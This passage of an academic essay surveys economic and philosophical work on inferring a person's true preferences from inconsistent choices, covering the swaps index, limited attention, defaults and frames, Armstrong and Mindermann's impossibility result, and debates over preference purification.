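| Orders from x | 30% | 30% |
| Orders from y | 70% | 70% |
| Swaps preference | y ≻ x | y ≻ x |

The swaps preference matches the second user's true preference but not the first's. No calculation that uses only these orders can identify both users' true preferences.

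Apesteguia and Ballester name limited attention as a leading case that their theorem does not cover. Economists model it with *consideration sets*: the person notices each option with some probability and takes the best of those she notices. In a menu of two, let a(x) and a(y) be these probabilities, with x the better option. She takes x with probability a(x). She takes y if she notices y and misses x, which has probability a(y)(1 − a(x)). The ranking therefore comes out wrong if

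a(y)(1 − a(x)) > a(x).

If she notices both options equally often, this inequality never holds, however inattentive she is. Limited attention can make the closest preference differ from the true one when she notices some options more often than others, as happens on any screen where one option is at the top and another is far below.

The evaluator cannot tell from the size of the swaps distance that the ranking is wrong. The distance is 0.3 for the first user. If she noticed x only 5% of the time, it would fall to 0.05, and she would appear almost perfectly consistent while getting her preferred lunch one day in twenty. Apesteguia and Ballester advise trusting the swaps preference more when the distance is low, which would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

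The theorem also assumes that a true preference exists. Suppose the two app users were a parent who always wants x and a teenager who always wants y, sharing an account on which the parent places 60% of the orders. The account's choices satisfy the inequality for x ≻ y, and the swaps preference is x ≻ y, with a distance of 0.4. But neither person made a mistake, and the ranking is wrong for the teenager.

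### Longer records

Even when the condition holds for a person's tendencies, a short record can violate it by chance. The lunch user's ranking of y over z is based on 17 orders from y and 13 from z. If she had chosen between them by tossing a fair coin each time, one restaurant would still have received at least 17 of the 30 orders about 58% of the time. An evaluator would therefore want more data.

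Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give conditions under which the best-fitting preference approaches the true one as data accumulate. An experimenter, Alice, repeatedly draws two options at random and asks Bob to choose one. Bob chooses the option he truly prefers with a probability above one half, which may differ from pair to pair. Alice then looks for the preference that contradicts the smallest share of his choices. With menus of two, this is the same as minimizing the swaps distance or Houtman and Maks's measure. As the number of choices grows, the probability that her estimate lies within any given distance of Bob's true preference approaches one. Alice doesn't need to know how likely Bob is to make a mistake on any pair.

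Alice does need to restrict the preferences she considers. If there are infinitely many options, a class that is too broad often contains a preference that fits every choice in a finite record, including the mistakes. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, Bob makes no mistakes. He chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger one, but Alice never offers him 0. She could fit his choices with a preference that agrees with his down to some tiny number and then reverses, ranking smaller numbers higher until 0 ties with 1 for first place. Whenever Bob's choice involving a smaller number contradicts this preference, she can move the turning point closer to 0. She could continue like this forever and never learn that 0 is Bob's last choice.

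Two requirements rule this out. First, if one option is at least as good as another, there must be a pair of options near them for which the preference is strict. Second, the class of preferences must contain the limit of any converging sequence of its members. Expected utility preferences over a fixed set of prizes meet both requirements if we exclude indifference among all options. Bob's true preference must also belong to the class, so the theorem doesn't help an evaluator who has imposed the wrong formula.

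The number of choices that Alice needs can be very large. For expected utility with d prizes, if Bob's probability of choosing correctly stays above one half by some fixed margin, Chambers and colleagues prove that a number of choices proportional to

(1/η)^(8(d − 1)) · ln(1/δ)

is enough to bring the error below a small η with probability at least 1 − δ. With three prizes, halving the error that Alice is willing to accept multiplies this number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The bound is a guarantee for the worst case, and she may need far fewer choices in practice. But it is a reminder that convergence in the long run promises little about a record of a few hundred choices.

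For menus of two, the requirement that Bob choose correctly more than half the time serves the same purpose as monotonicity. The app user who notices x 30% of the time doesn't meet this requirement. An evaluator who saw ten of her orders might still hesitate between x and y, but after ten thousand he would be virtually certain, mistakenly, that she prefers y.

### Random purchases within a budget

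Shopping creates a further difficulty because there are infinitely many affordable baskets, and a person who makes random mistakes may never buy the same one twice. Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, extend the theorem to this setting. They measure the swaps distance by the size of the affordable region that a preference ranks above the basket bought. They also divide the person's behaviour into two parts. The first is spread over the whole affordable region, with a density that can be higher at some baskets than at others. The second is concentrated on single baskets or thin lines.

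Their version of monotonicity has two requirements, which must hold for each budget separately:

- In the spread-out part, better baskets have at least as high a density as worse ones.
- In the concentrated part, every basket is among the best that the person can afford.

If both hold, the true preference is a swaps preference. Suppose someone buys her best affordable basket 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, with every affordable basket equally likely. Lu and Netzer prove that the random purchases add the same amount to the distance of every preference they allow. This is because the size of the region above a basket corresponds to the probability that a second random basket is better, and for two random baskets that probability is one half under any preference. Only the other 90% of purchases therefore affect which preference is closest. If the record covers all possible prices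 and the preferences satisfy some regularity conditions, no other preference fits as well as the true one.

These results concern the probabilities behind a person's purchases, which no one observes directly. Lu and Netzer call perfect observation of these probabilities an "admittedly heroic assumption". An actual record is a finite list of baskets, so it consists entirely of concentrated choices. If the second requirement were applied to this list, every purchase would have to be optimal, which is impossible when the purchases violate GARP. The extension is therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that inconsistent shopping data have no best-fitting utility function under this distance.

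The second requirement also fails for a natural kind of mistake. Suppose a café customer knows to spend her whole budget but has trouble dividing it between coffee and tea. She buys her best basket 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the baskets that use up her money. These all lie on the budget line, which is too thin to count as part of the spread-out choices. The preference that best fits her purchases from a single budget is indifference between all the baskets on that line. An evaluator would conclude that she regards coffee and tea as interchangeable at the café's prices, even if she cares a great deal about the mix. Requiring some taste for variety doesn't solve the problem, because preferences closer to indifference still fit better than the true one.

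The evaluator can correct for this by describing each purchase by the amount of coffee alone. This remedy works only if the customer spends her whole budget every time, so that the amount of coffee determines the amount of tea. The random purchases then spread evenly over the possible amounts and cancel out as before, and her true preference is again among those that fit best.

Lu and Netzer's insurance example resists even this remedy. A woman has wealth w and would lose d in an accident. Insurance costs q for each unit of cover, which is more than the probability p of an accident, so the insurer makes a profit. Her utility from an amount of money m is −e^(−βm), where β measures how strongly she dislikes risk. Her best policy leaves her with

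w − qd + K/β

if there is no accident, where K is a positive number that depends on p and q. With full cover, she would keep w − qd. The more she dislikes risk, the closer her best policy comes to full cover.

Suppose her true β is 2, but her mood varies, and she buys the policy that is best for a β drawn evenly from 1 to 3. Her policies leave her with between K/3 and K more than full cover would. In half of her purchases, her momentary β is above 2, and she keeps between K/3 and K/2 more. These purchases fall within a quarter of the range, while the other half are spread over the remaining three quarters. Because β is in the denominator, evenly spread moods lead to purchases that cluster at the cautious end.

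If the evaluator describes each policy by two amounts, the money she has if there is an accident and the money she has if there isn't, all the purchases lie on a line and the best-fitting preference is indifferent among them. If he uses only the money she has without an accident, and considers only policies in the range she buys from, the best-fitting preference always favours more cover. Among utility functions of this form, that means a β of 3 or more. He would conclude that she is always at least as cautious as in her most cautious moments, and would sell her more overpriced insurance than is good for her.

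Labelling each policy by the β for which it is best would not help either. Her purchases would then be evenly spread from 1 to 3, and every ranking of the policies would fit equally well. The random utility model avoids this problem because it adds a separate error to the value of each option, whereas here a single error in her attitude to risk changes the value of all the policies together.

### Defaults and other frames

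A preselected option or the order of a list can push a person's mistakes in a particular direction. Economists call such features frames, because they can change the choice without changing the value of the options. A default that never changes is one of the simplest cases in which the theorem fails. Lu and Netzer note that if someone usually keeps whatever a form has preselected, and the preselected basket is not her best, her true preference is not a swaps preference.

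Frames distort the swaps preference less if they vary. Suppose an app user truly prefers restaurant x to y. She orders from x 90% of the time when the app preselects x, and 40% of the time when it preselects y. If each restaurant is the default on half the days, she orders from x 65% of the time overall, and the swaps preference correctly ranks x first. If y is the default on nine days out of ten, she orders from x only 45% of the time, and the swaps preference ranks y first. This error occurs whenever y is the default on more than four days out of five, even though only the app's settings have changed.

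For budgets, Lu and Netzer make this idea precise with a weaker form of monotonicity. A better basket's density must be at least as high as a worse one's on average over the frames that the person encounters with the same budget, weighted by how often she encounters each, rather than under every frame. Two defaults that bias choices equally in opposite directions can then cancel out. If a frame only distracts people, so that they choose at random more often, the original condition still holds.

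The averaging applies only to the spread-out part of behaviour. Any single basket the person buys with positive probability must still be one of her best under every frame. A default that draws people towards similar baskets can satisfy this condition. But many people keep the default itself, and varying the default doesn't make those purchases optimal. With a finite number of options, the theorem treats all choices alike, so averaging can correct for exact defaults too, as it does for the app user.

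In a December 2013 draft, Apesteguia and Ballester also find that when people show the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once they own it, the swaps preference is the one that doesn't depend on what the person owns. They also consider people who give extra weight to the present. Such a person may take 100 euros today over 110 next week but choose the 110 if both payments are delayed by a year. Among preferences that treat all dates consistently, and under certain regularity conditions, they find that the swaps preference is the patient, long-run one.

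The October 2014 version leaves out both results and concentrates on random mistakes. The result about time also depends on which preference counts as the true one. If the wish for money today is part of what a person really wants, a method that finds her long-run preference has not found her true one. The calculation can't show whether that wish is part of her true preference, because it includes only preferences that treat all dates consistently.

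### Costly information and corrected weights

People sometimes give their options too little attention for good reason, because finding out more takes time or effort. In Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay's model of this *rational inattention*, a person starts with beliefs about what each option is worth, decides how much time or effort to spend learning more, and then chooses. Lu and Netzer use the model to construct two examples in which monotonicity fails. Both examples have two possible situations. In the first, x is worth 2 and y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0 and y is worth 1.

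Suppose the first situation has a probability of 60%. The person then expects x to be better and doesn't look into it very closely. She takes x about 89% of the time overall, and about 74% of the time even in the second situation, where y is better. An evaluator who sees only her choices in the second situation would conclude that she prefers x there.

Now suppose the first situation has a probability of 35%. On average, x is worth 0.7 and y is worth 0.65, so x is the better choice for someone who has to commit in advance. But the person takes x only about 45% of the time, because y is better in most cases and she usually learns enough to take it when it is. When x is better, though, it is better by twice as much. Counting her choices reflects how often each option is better but not by how much. An evaluator who used the swaps preference to pick one option for her in advance would therefore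 pick y, which is worth less on average.

An evaluator who knows what people notice can sometimes correct for their limited attention. For this, Apesteguia and Ballester propose the *non-neutral swaps index*, the version of their measure that gives each pair of options its own weight.

For the app user who notices x 30% of the time and always notices y, a suitable weight for each choice that contradicts a ranking is the probability that she noticed the option she passed over. Passing over x then has a weight of 0.3, because she probably didn't see it, and passing over y has a weight of 1. Under the ranking x ≻ y, her orders from y contradict the ranking, and their weighted total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Under y ≻ x, her orders from x contradict it, and their total is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The first total is smaller, so the corrected calculation ranks x first, which is right.

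These weights work for any number of options as long as the person notices each one independently, with a probability that doesn't depend on the menu, and takes the best of those she notices. The proof again swaps neighbours in the ranking. Suppose x is better than y. In any menu with both, she takes x if she notices it and misses everything better. To take y, she must notice y and miss x and everything else better than y. Multiplying the frequency of each choice by the probability of noticing the other option removes any advantage y gets from being more visible. The product is then larger for x, so moving x above y lowers the total.

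The weights must come from something other than the record of choices, because the orders alone fit both users equally well. If the evaluator applies the same weights to the user who prefers y and sometimes taps x by accident, the totals are again 0.21 and 0.3. He would then rank x first for her too, and an agent that followed his ranking would order her x, which she has only ever ordered by accident.

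## How to tell a mistake from a preference

When a lunch app user orders from y on 70 days out of 100, her orders alone can't show whether she prefers y or prefers x and usually overlooks it. To find out, an evaluator has to assume something about how people make mistakes, or find evidence beyond the orders.

### Why more observation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They split a person into two parts. A reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation, according to how much she values it. A planner p turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. Someone who observes her behaviour π knows only that

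p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that every reward function, combined with some planner, produces π. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is. Suppose a user orders from y every day. She may prefer y and choose what she prefers, prefer x and always choose what she likes less, or have no preference and order from y out of habit. The second explanation is implausible, but her orders don't rule it out.

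The theorem is generous to the observer, who knows what the person would do in every situation and how her actions change the world. It is also very permissive about people, since it allows any planner at all. Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simple ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that would help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Applying p to R produces π, so no explanation of π can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this limit:

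- She values nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She values exactly what she does, and her planner always takes the most valuable action.
- She values everything except what she does, and her planner always takes the least valuable action.

Her choices are all correct under the second explanation and all mistaken under the third. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also turns any sensible explanation into an opposite one that is almost as simple. We therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid by favoring simple explanations.

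These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the correct explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for instance, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think that telling mistakes from preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, would settle the rest. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) offers some support, since it identifies welfare from ordinary, error-prone choices under one specific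 model of limited attention.

The best-fitting preference already depends on the normative assumption that people try to take the best option and make as few mistakes as is consistent with their choices. This excludes the user who always takes what she likes less. Unfortunately, it also excludes the user who prefers x but usually overlooks it, even though there is nothing strange about her.

### Stating a theory of mistakes

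If some assumption is unavoidable, an economist can at least state it and test it. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes doing this in three steps. The first is to find a setting where people's preferences are obvious, so that their choices reveal their beliefs. The second is to compare these beliefs with the facts. If they differ, the third is to look for a theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour elsewhere, and use it to infer less obvious preferences.

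The main example in Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after several heads in a row, tails is due. Before seeing any flips of a fair coin, a woman chooses a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails over one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. After the coin lands heads three times, she chooses the second bet instead. Unless money is worth more to her when a coin lands tails, she must now believe that tails is more likely.

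Next, she bets for fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She thinks tails is more likely, so she is accepting less fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges, and must like oranges more than apples. An economist who insisted that she makes no mistakes would have to say that she enjoys betting on a change, and could conclude nothing about which fruit she prefers.

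The same approach could help with the lunch app. Right after the user orders from y, the evaluator could offer her a small reward for correctly saying whether x is open. If she often says x is closed when it is open, he has evidence that she overlooks it.

One objection is that a theory of mistakes goes beyond what people's choices show. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that every welfare judgement does. Someone who takes candy when she could have had an apple might be better off with only the apple on offer, because the sight of candy tempts her. Her choices between the two can't show how she would feel without the candy. Even if she never gives up the option of candy, that may only be because she doesn't want to admit that she can't resist it. Economists who ignore such cases also make an assumption, though a familiar one.

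A harder problem is that two theories of the same mistake can lead to opposite advice. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics and would commit to this now if she could. During labour, she chooses to have them. Her prediction was wrong, but it isn't clear which choice was better for her. The later choice was better if she had underestimated the pain, but the earlier one was better if she lacked the self-control to carry out a good plan.

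Further evidence can sometimes distinguish between such theories. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study by Louis Giordano and colleagues, in which long-time heroin addicts put a price on a dose of a heroin substitute that they would receive at a set future time. Those who had just had a dose offered significantly less than those who were in withdrawal. A lack of self-control at that future time would not explain the difference, because the future situation was the same for both groups. Even experienced addicts seem to forget how strong a craving is when they don't have one.

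An economist with a tested theory of mistakes no longer looks for the best-fitting preference, the ranking that minimizes mistakes. The theory gives him a reason to expect certain mistakes, so he can allow for them.

### Several rankings from a complete record

A theory of mistakes can leave a person's ranking open even if she has chosen from every possible menu. Suppose the traveller takes the train over the coach, the coach over the flight and the flight over the train, and books the train when all three are available. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) uses this pattern to compare several models, including two about attention.

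In the *limited-attention* model, removing an option that the person hasn't noticed never affects which other options she notices. If the traveller had overlooked the coach in the full menu, removing it would not have changed her choice. But without the coach, she switches from the train to the flight. She must therefore have noticed the coach and preferred the train to it. We can't infer anything more about her ranking under this model, so the flight could be first, second or last.

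In the *overwhelming-choice* model, people overlook options because there are too many, so anything they notice in a large menu they also notice in any smaller menu that includes it. The traveller noticed the train among three options, so she also noticed it when the only alternative was the flight. She took the flight, so she must prefer it to the train. Under this model, the coach could rank anywhere. Her best-fitting preference, which puts the train first and the flight last, is therefore impossible here, although the limited-attention model allows it.

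Akgün and Gerasimou list every combination of ranking and attention pattern that fits a set of choices. They use constraint programming, which rules out impossible combinations without checking each one. For the traveller's choices, they find 11 combinations under the limited-attention model and 6 under the overwhelming-choice model. If we keep only the combinations in which she notices as much as possible, three remain under each model, one for each ranking the model allows.

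They also analyse an experiment in which 277 members of a knitting website chose from each of the 11 possible menus of two or more dresses, drawn from a set of four. A single ranking explained all the choices of 195 participants. Of the other 82, the limited-attention model perfectly explained the choices of 75, and the overwhelming-choice model those of 51. These fits are weaker evidence for the models than the counts suggest, because the models also explained 37% and 35%, respectively, of records randomly generated by computer. The same selection left an average of 8 and 11 combinations per participant, respectively, though some may share a ranking.

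In a second experiment, with five ponchos and no menus of three, the limited-attention model fitted all 167 inconsistent participants. It also fitted all 10,000 random records, so its fit can't show that any participant overlooked a poncho.

The ordinary best fit was much more definite. Among the 82 inconsistent participants in the dress experiment, an average of only 1.5 rankings tied for requiring the fewest discarded choices. This is convenient for an evaluator who needs one answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right.

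### Leaving out suspect choices

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose leaving out choices that a person made under a misunderstanding. If the traveller took the coach on the six strike days because she had misread the airline's baggage fee, the evaluator would drop those bookings. The other eleven bookings would then perfectly fit the ranking of flight first, train second and coach third, so the flight would move from last place to first.

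If the misunderstanding instead affected the three days when she flew, the ranking train, coach, flight fits the remaining fourteen bookings. The result depends on which choices the evaluator leaves out, so he needs evidence independent of the ranking he hopes to confirm. A misread fee is good evidence because he can compare what she believed with the actual price. If he leaves out the flights merely because they contradict her best-fitting preference, he is repeating the method behind Houtman and Maks's measure and learns nothing new.

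Most cases are less clear than a misread fee. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* points out that people choose inconsistently for reasons economists do not fully understand. It is therefore often unclear whether a choice is a mistake, and any mistake that nobody spots stays in the record of choices.

An evaluator can exclude some choices and still find the best-fitting preference by computing the ranking closest to those that remain. Bernheim and Rangel themselves use the remaining choices to build a more cautious welfare ranking, which leaves some options unranked.

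### What informed people choose

Another way to find mistakes is to compare people's choices with those of people who know more. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) studied headache remedies, where the store brand is physically equivalent to the national brand. According to NBER's *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014), the store brand can cost as little as one third as much. Bronnenberg and colleagues matched six years of household purchases with store prices and a survey of what shoppers knew. Pharmacists bought the national brand 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer.

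If pharmacists differed from other shoppers only in what they know, about two thirds of the average consumer's national-brand purchases would be mistakes. But pharmacists may differ in other ways, and some shoppers have reasons that a pharmacist's knowledge wouldn't change. In a report on Alabama Public Radio (2013), one man said he didn't want his wife to think he was cheap, a woman said Bayer reminded her of her grandmother, and a lawyer had decided that avoiding the research was worth a couple of dollars.

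The method also works better for some products than for others. For staples such as salt and sugar, national brands' share of spending was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar shoppers. Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute to mistakes a sizable share of the extra money people pay for national brands across 50 health categories, but a much smaller share in most of the 241 food and drink categories. People can reasonably disagree about ketchup, and even more about lunch, so what well-informed diners order is weak evidence of what another user would like.

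We can't detect a mistake that someone makes every time from the best-fitting preference. A shopper who always buys the expensive pills has a swaps distance of zero, and her best-fitting preference ranks them first. Pharmacists' choices are a reason to doubt this ranking, but if we rely on them, we replace it with someone else's. This may be acceptable for public advice about painkillers, though it could easily be wrong for the woman who thinks of her grandmother.

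### Asking people to reconsider

One can also show people their own inconsistencies and let them decide, instead of consulting experts. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 laboratory participants, mostly students. They first saw rules of consistent choice, such as transitivity (someone who takes A over B and B over C also takes A over C). For each rule, they could select it to determine a choice for them or make the choice themselves. They then chose between lotteries, and finally saw every case in which their choices had broken a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

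About 85% of participants selected each rule, but they were no less likely to break it than those who didn't. In 468 cases, participants broke a rule they had selected. They changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Transitivity matters most for the best-fitting preference. Participants who had selected it broke it 41 times, and they changed their choices to fit it in 66% of those cases and dropped it in 5%.

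To check whether people simply do what a rule tells them, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a deliberately unreasonable opposite of each rule. Only about 10% of participants selected these opposites, and when their choices broke one, they were more likely to drop it than to change the choices. This is fairly convincing evidence that participants in the laboratory weren't just following rules. The evidence is weaker for an online version with 500 people, which tested only one rule, independence, and its opposite. Independence says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Online participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, the same rate as for its opposite.

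Whether a choice reflects a mistake or a preference also depends on the kind of choice. Someone who gives money away in an economic game, for example, may do so deliberately. In *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, Tosun and Navarro-Martinez let people reconsider their departures from rational play in such games and conclude that most of these departures reflected preferences.

The laboratory results support the idea behind the best-fitting preference, that many inconsistencies are mistakes by people's own standards. They do not show that the closest ranking is the right one, because there is more than one way to remove a cycle. If the traveller looked at her bookings, she might say she should have taken the train on the three days she flew, which would confirm her best-fitting preference, or that she should have flown on the six days she took the coach, which would overturn it. An evaluator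 can therefore use reconsideration as a test, at least for people willing to go through their old choices. People may also tire of reconsidering. In a version of the experiment where making one's own choice cost a dollar, participants left 33% of their first violations unresolved and 65% of their last.

### How long people take

People tend to decide quickly when one option seems much better and slowly when two seem about equal. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer use this to learn more from choices that contain random errors. Suppose an evaluator times a user's choices between x and y. Their condition for concluding that she prefers x is that, for every time limit t,

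number of choices of x within t ≥ number of choices of y within t.

To see why this works, let v be how much better x seems than y at the moment of choice. She takes x when v is positive and y when it is negative, and she decides faster the further v is from zero. Her choices within a given time are therefore those in which v is further from zero than some amount d. If x is ahead at every time limit, v lies above d at least as often as it lies below −d, whatever d is. The average of v,

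∫₀^∞ [P(v > d) − P(v < −d)] dd,

then can't be negative. If her errors average out to zero, this average is the true difference in value, so x is at least as good for her as y.

The condition is useful when errors are lopsided, as with the user who always judges x correctly, at 5, but usually overrates y. To her, y seems worth 6 in 60% of cases and 1 in the rest, so the swaps preference wrongly ranks y first. She chooses y slowly, because 6 is close to 5, and x quickly, because 1 is far below 5. She has therefore chosen x more often than y by a short time limit, but y more often by a long one. The condition holds for neither option, which should make the evaluator doubt the swaps preference but doesn't prove that x is better.

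In a menu of two, the condition can never overturn the best-fitting preference, because an option that is ahead at every time limit is also ahead once all the choices are in. Response times can therefore only confirm the majority choice or cast doubt on it, and they can confirm it wrongly. A user who prefers x but doesn't see it may tap y immediately, and the evaluator would mistake her speed for a strong preference.

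Response times can be hard to interpret even in an experiment. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online version, people who changed their choices to fit the independence rule first clicked after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. The faster group may have felt more strongly about the rule, or the slower group may have been confused. Nielsen and Rehbeck call the evidence correlational and don't choose between these explanations.

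### Changing the frame

An evaluator who can change the app can test the two explanations for the user's 70 orders from y more directly by moving x to the top of the screen. If she prefers x and used to overlook it, she will now order from it almost every day. If she prefers y and sometimes tapped x by accident, she will still order mostly from y.

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck use frames to study whole populations. Suppose an app preselects one of two restaurants at random for each new user. When it preselects x, 90% order from x, and when it preselects y, 40% do. If nobody avoids a restaurant because the app preselected it, then 40% of users would take x under either default, 10% would take y under either, and the remaining 50% would take whatever the app preselects. Goldin and Reck treat the choices of people who ignore the default as their preferences. Of these users,

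40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

prefer x. Unlike a count of all orders, this share doesn't depend on how often the app uses each default.

The method replaces the best-fitting preference with an estimate that covers only half the users. The other half may have different tastes, perhaps because people who don't care much about lunch are more likely to accept a default. The share of all users who prefer x could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of the other half prefer it, to 90%, if all of them do. To narrow this range, an evaluator has to assume that users who accept the default resemble those who ignore it, at least among people of similar age or income. Even with a precise share, the evaluator would not know which of the users who accept the default prefer x.

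An evaluator could try many frames on a single person. Jean-Michel Benkert and Nick Netzer find that whether this reveals enough to identify the frame under which she chooses best depends on how she makes mistakes. Suppose a user reads down the list and takes the first restaurant that is good enough. When the evaluator moves x to the top, she switches to x, just like the user who had been overlooking it. By trying every order, he could find out which restaurants are good enough for her, but not which of them she likes best, because she takes whichever of them comes first.

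## Whether there is one preference to recover, and whether satisfying it is good for the person

The lunch app user who takes the first restaurant that is good enough may have no favourite among the good ones, which would make premise (1) false of her. Someone else may have a complete ranking and still not benefit from getting what she prefers, which would make premise (4) false.

### The inner rational agent

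Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists have no general reason to expect a true preference behind inconsistent choices. They criticise what they call preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Using the preference that best fits a person's choices to judge their welfare does much the same by calculation.

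Their main example comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. Customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Sunstein and Thaler advise her to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement, meaning what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

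The objection to this standard goes step by step:

- The position of a dish has no bearing on a customer's interests.
- Her true preference is supposed to be her own judgement, and not an objective fact such as which of two tariffs is cheaper.
- It can only tell the director which display is better if it stays the same under every display.
- The customer must therefore be capable of some error-free reasoning that leads from what she cares about to a single ranking of the dishes.
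- Nobody has described this reasoning, and sound reasoning may leave two dishes unranked.

Infante and colleagues call the assumed capacity an inner rational agent, enclosed in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They claim only that the method proceeds as if there were such an agent, not that economists literally believe in one.

To see whether error-free reasoning would produce a ranking, they imagine a customer called Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front. He would even pay a little extra for it, so he isn't indifferent. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory, and knows every published fact. If Sunstein and Thaler are right, SuperReasoner's choices reveal Joe's true preference.

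SuperReasoner knows how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. He could calculate its overall value if a formula combined health and enjoyment into a single number, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he still feels the same pull as Joe towards the dish at the front, and he can give in to it without breaking any rule of reasoning. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to rank these arbitrarily, and the director would learn nothing about Joe from that ranking.

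So Joe's inconsistency is not evidence of a mistake. He may still have a true preference, but anyone who attributes one to him needs some other reason.

Sometimes there is one preference to recover. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same electricity at a higher price have probably made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. The traveller's misread baggage fee is similar. Other choices can't be checked against a preference everyone shares. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

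People can sometimes resolve a conflict by thinking about it, and this may look like discovering a preference. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage described his own choices between hypothetical gambles. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, the two preferences violate expected utility theory, which he defended.

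Savage then pictured each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so only the other 11 mattered. In both choices, he was therefore deciding between $500,000 on all 11 of those tickets and $2,500,000 on 10 of them with nothing on the last. He found that he preferred the certain $500,000, so he reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error.

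Infante and colleagues object that Savage only added a third judgement to the two that conflicted and decided to trust it most. Someone else might reflect differently and reach the opposite preference. Reflection can lead a person to a consistent preference he is willing to live with, but it doesn't follow that he held it all along. The same doubt applies to the participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment who revised their choices to fit a rule.

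### Replies from Hausman and Bernheim

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification, with reservations. He defines a preference as a person's ranking of two options after she has thought about everything she considers relevant to their value. This explains why preferences shouldn't run in cycles, since an option can't be more valuable than itself. It also explains why they shouldn't depend on a display the person considers irrelevant. But Hausman accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked, perhaps including cake and fruit.

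He also argues that we can learn Joe's preference without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that regret can depend on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit.

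Whether Joe is like this is a question of fact that their story doesn't settle. An evaluator could ask him in different places, both when he is hungry and when he isn't, whether he regrets what he chose for lunch. If he always regrets the cake and never the fruit, Hausman is probably right about him. If his regrets change with his surroundings, they can't show which of his choices was the mistake.

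*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another way to do without the inner agent, by basing purification on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons). An economist can then call the traveller's cycle irrational without imagining a flawless reasoner inside her. But the traveller could remove the cycle by changing any one of her three habits, and consistency alone doesn't favour one change over another.

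Bernheim, who with Rangel proposed leaving misunderstood choices out of welfare analysis, argues that we can correct people's mistakes without assuming they have a true preference. He distinguishes direct judgements, about outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about the means to those outcomes. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes apples more than pears, but she takes the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas, which she likes best. We can confirm her mistake by looking in the box, without questioning her taste in fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has discredited some indirect judgements but no direct ones.

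Bernheim regards true preferences, as economists usually understand them, as fictions. A person may enjoy a good wine while a mosquito bite itches, and she weighs the two against each other only when she has to make a choice or answer a question. The weights can change with the context, so even her direct judgements may conflict. Consistent choices may only mean that she weighs things in a similar way each time. Bernheim would exclude some choices and accept any conflicts that remain among the rest.

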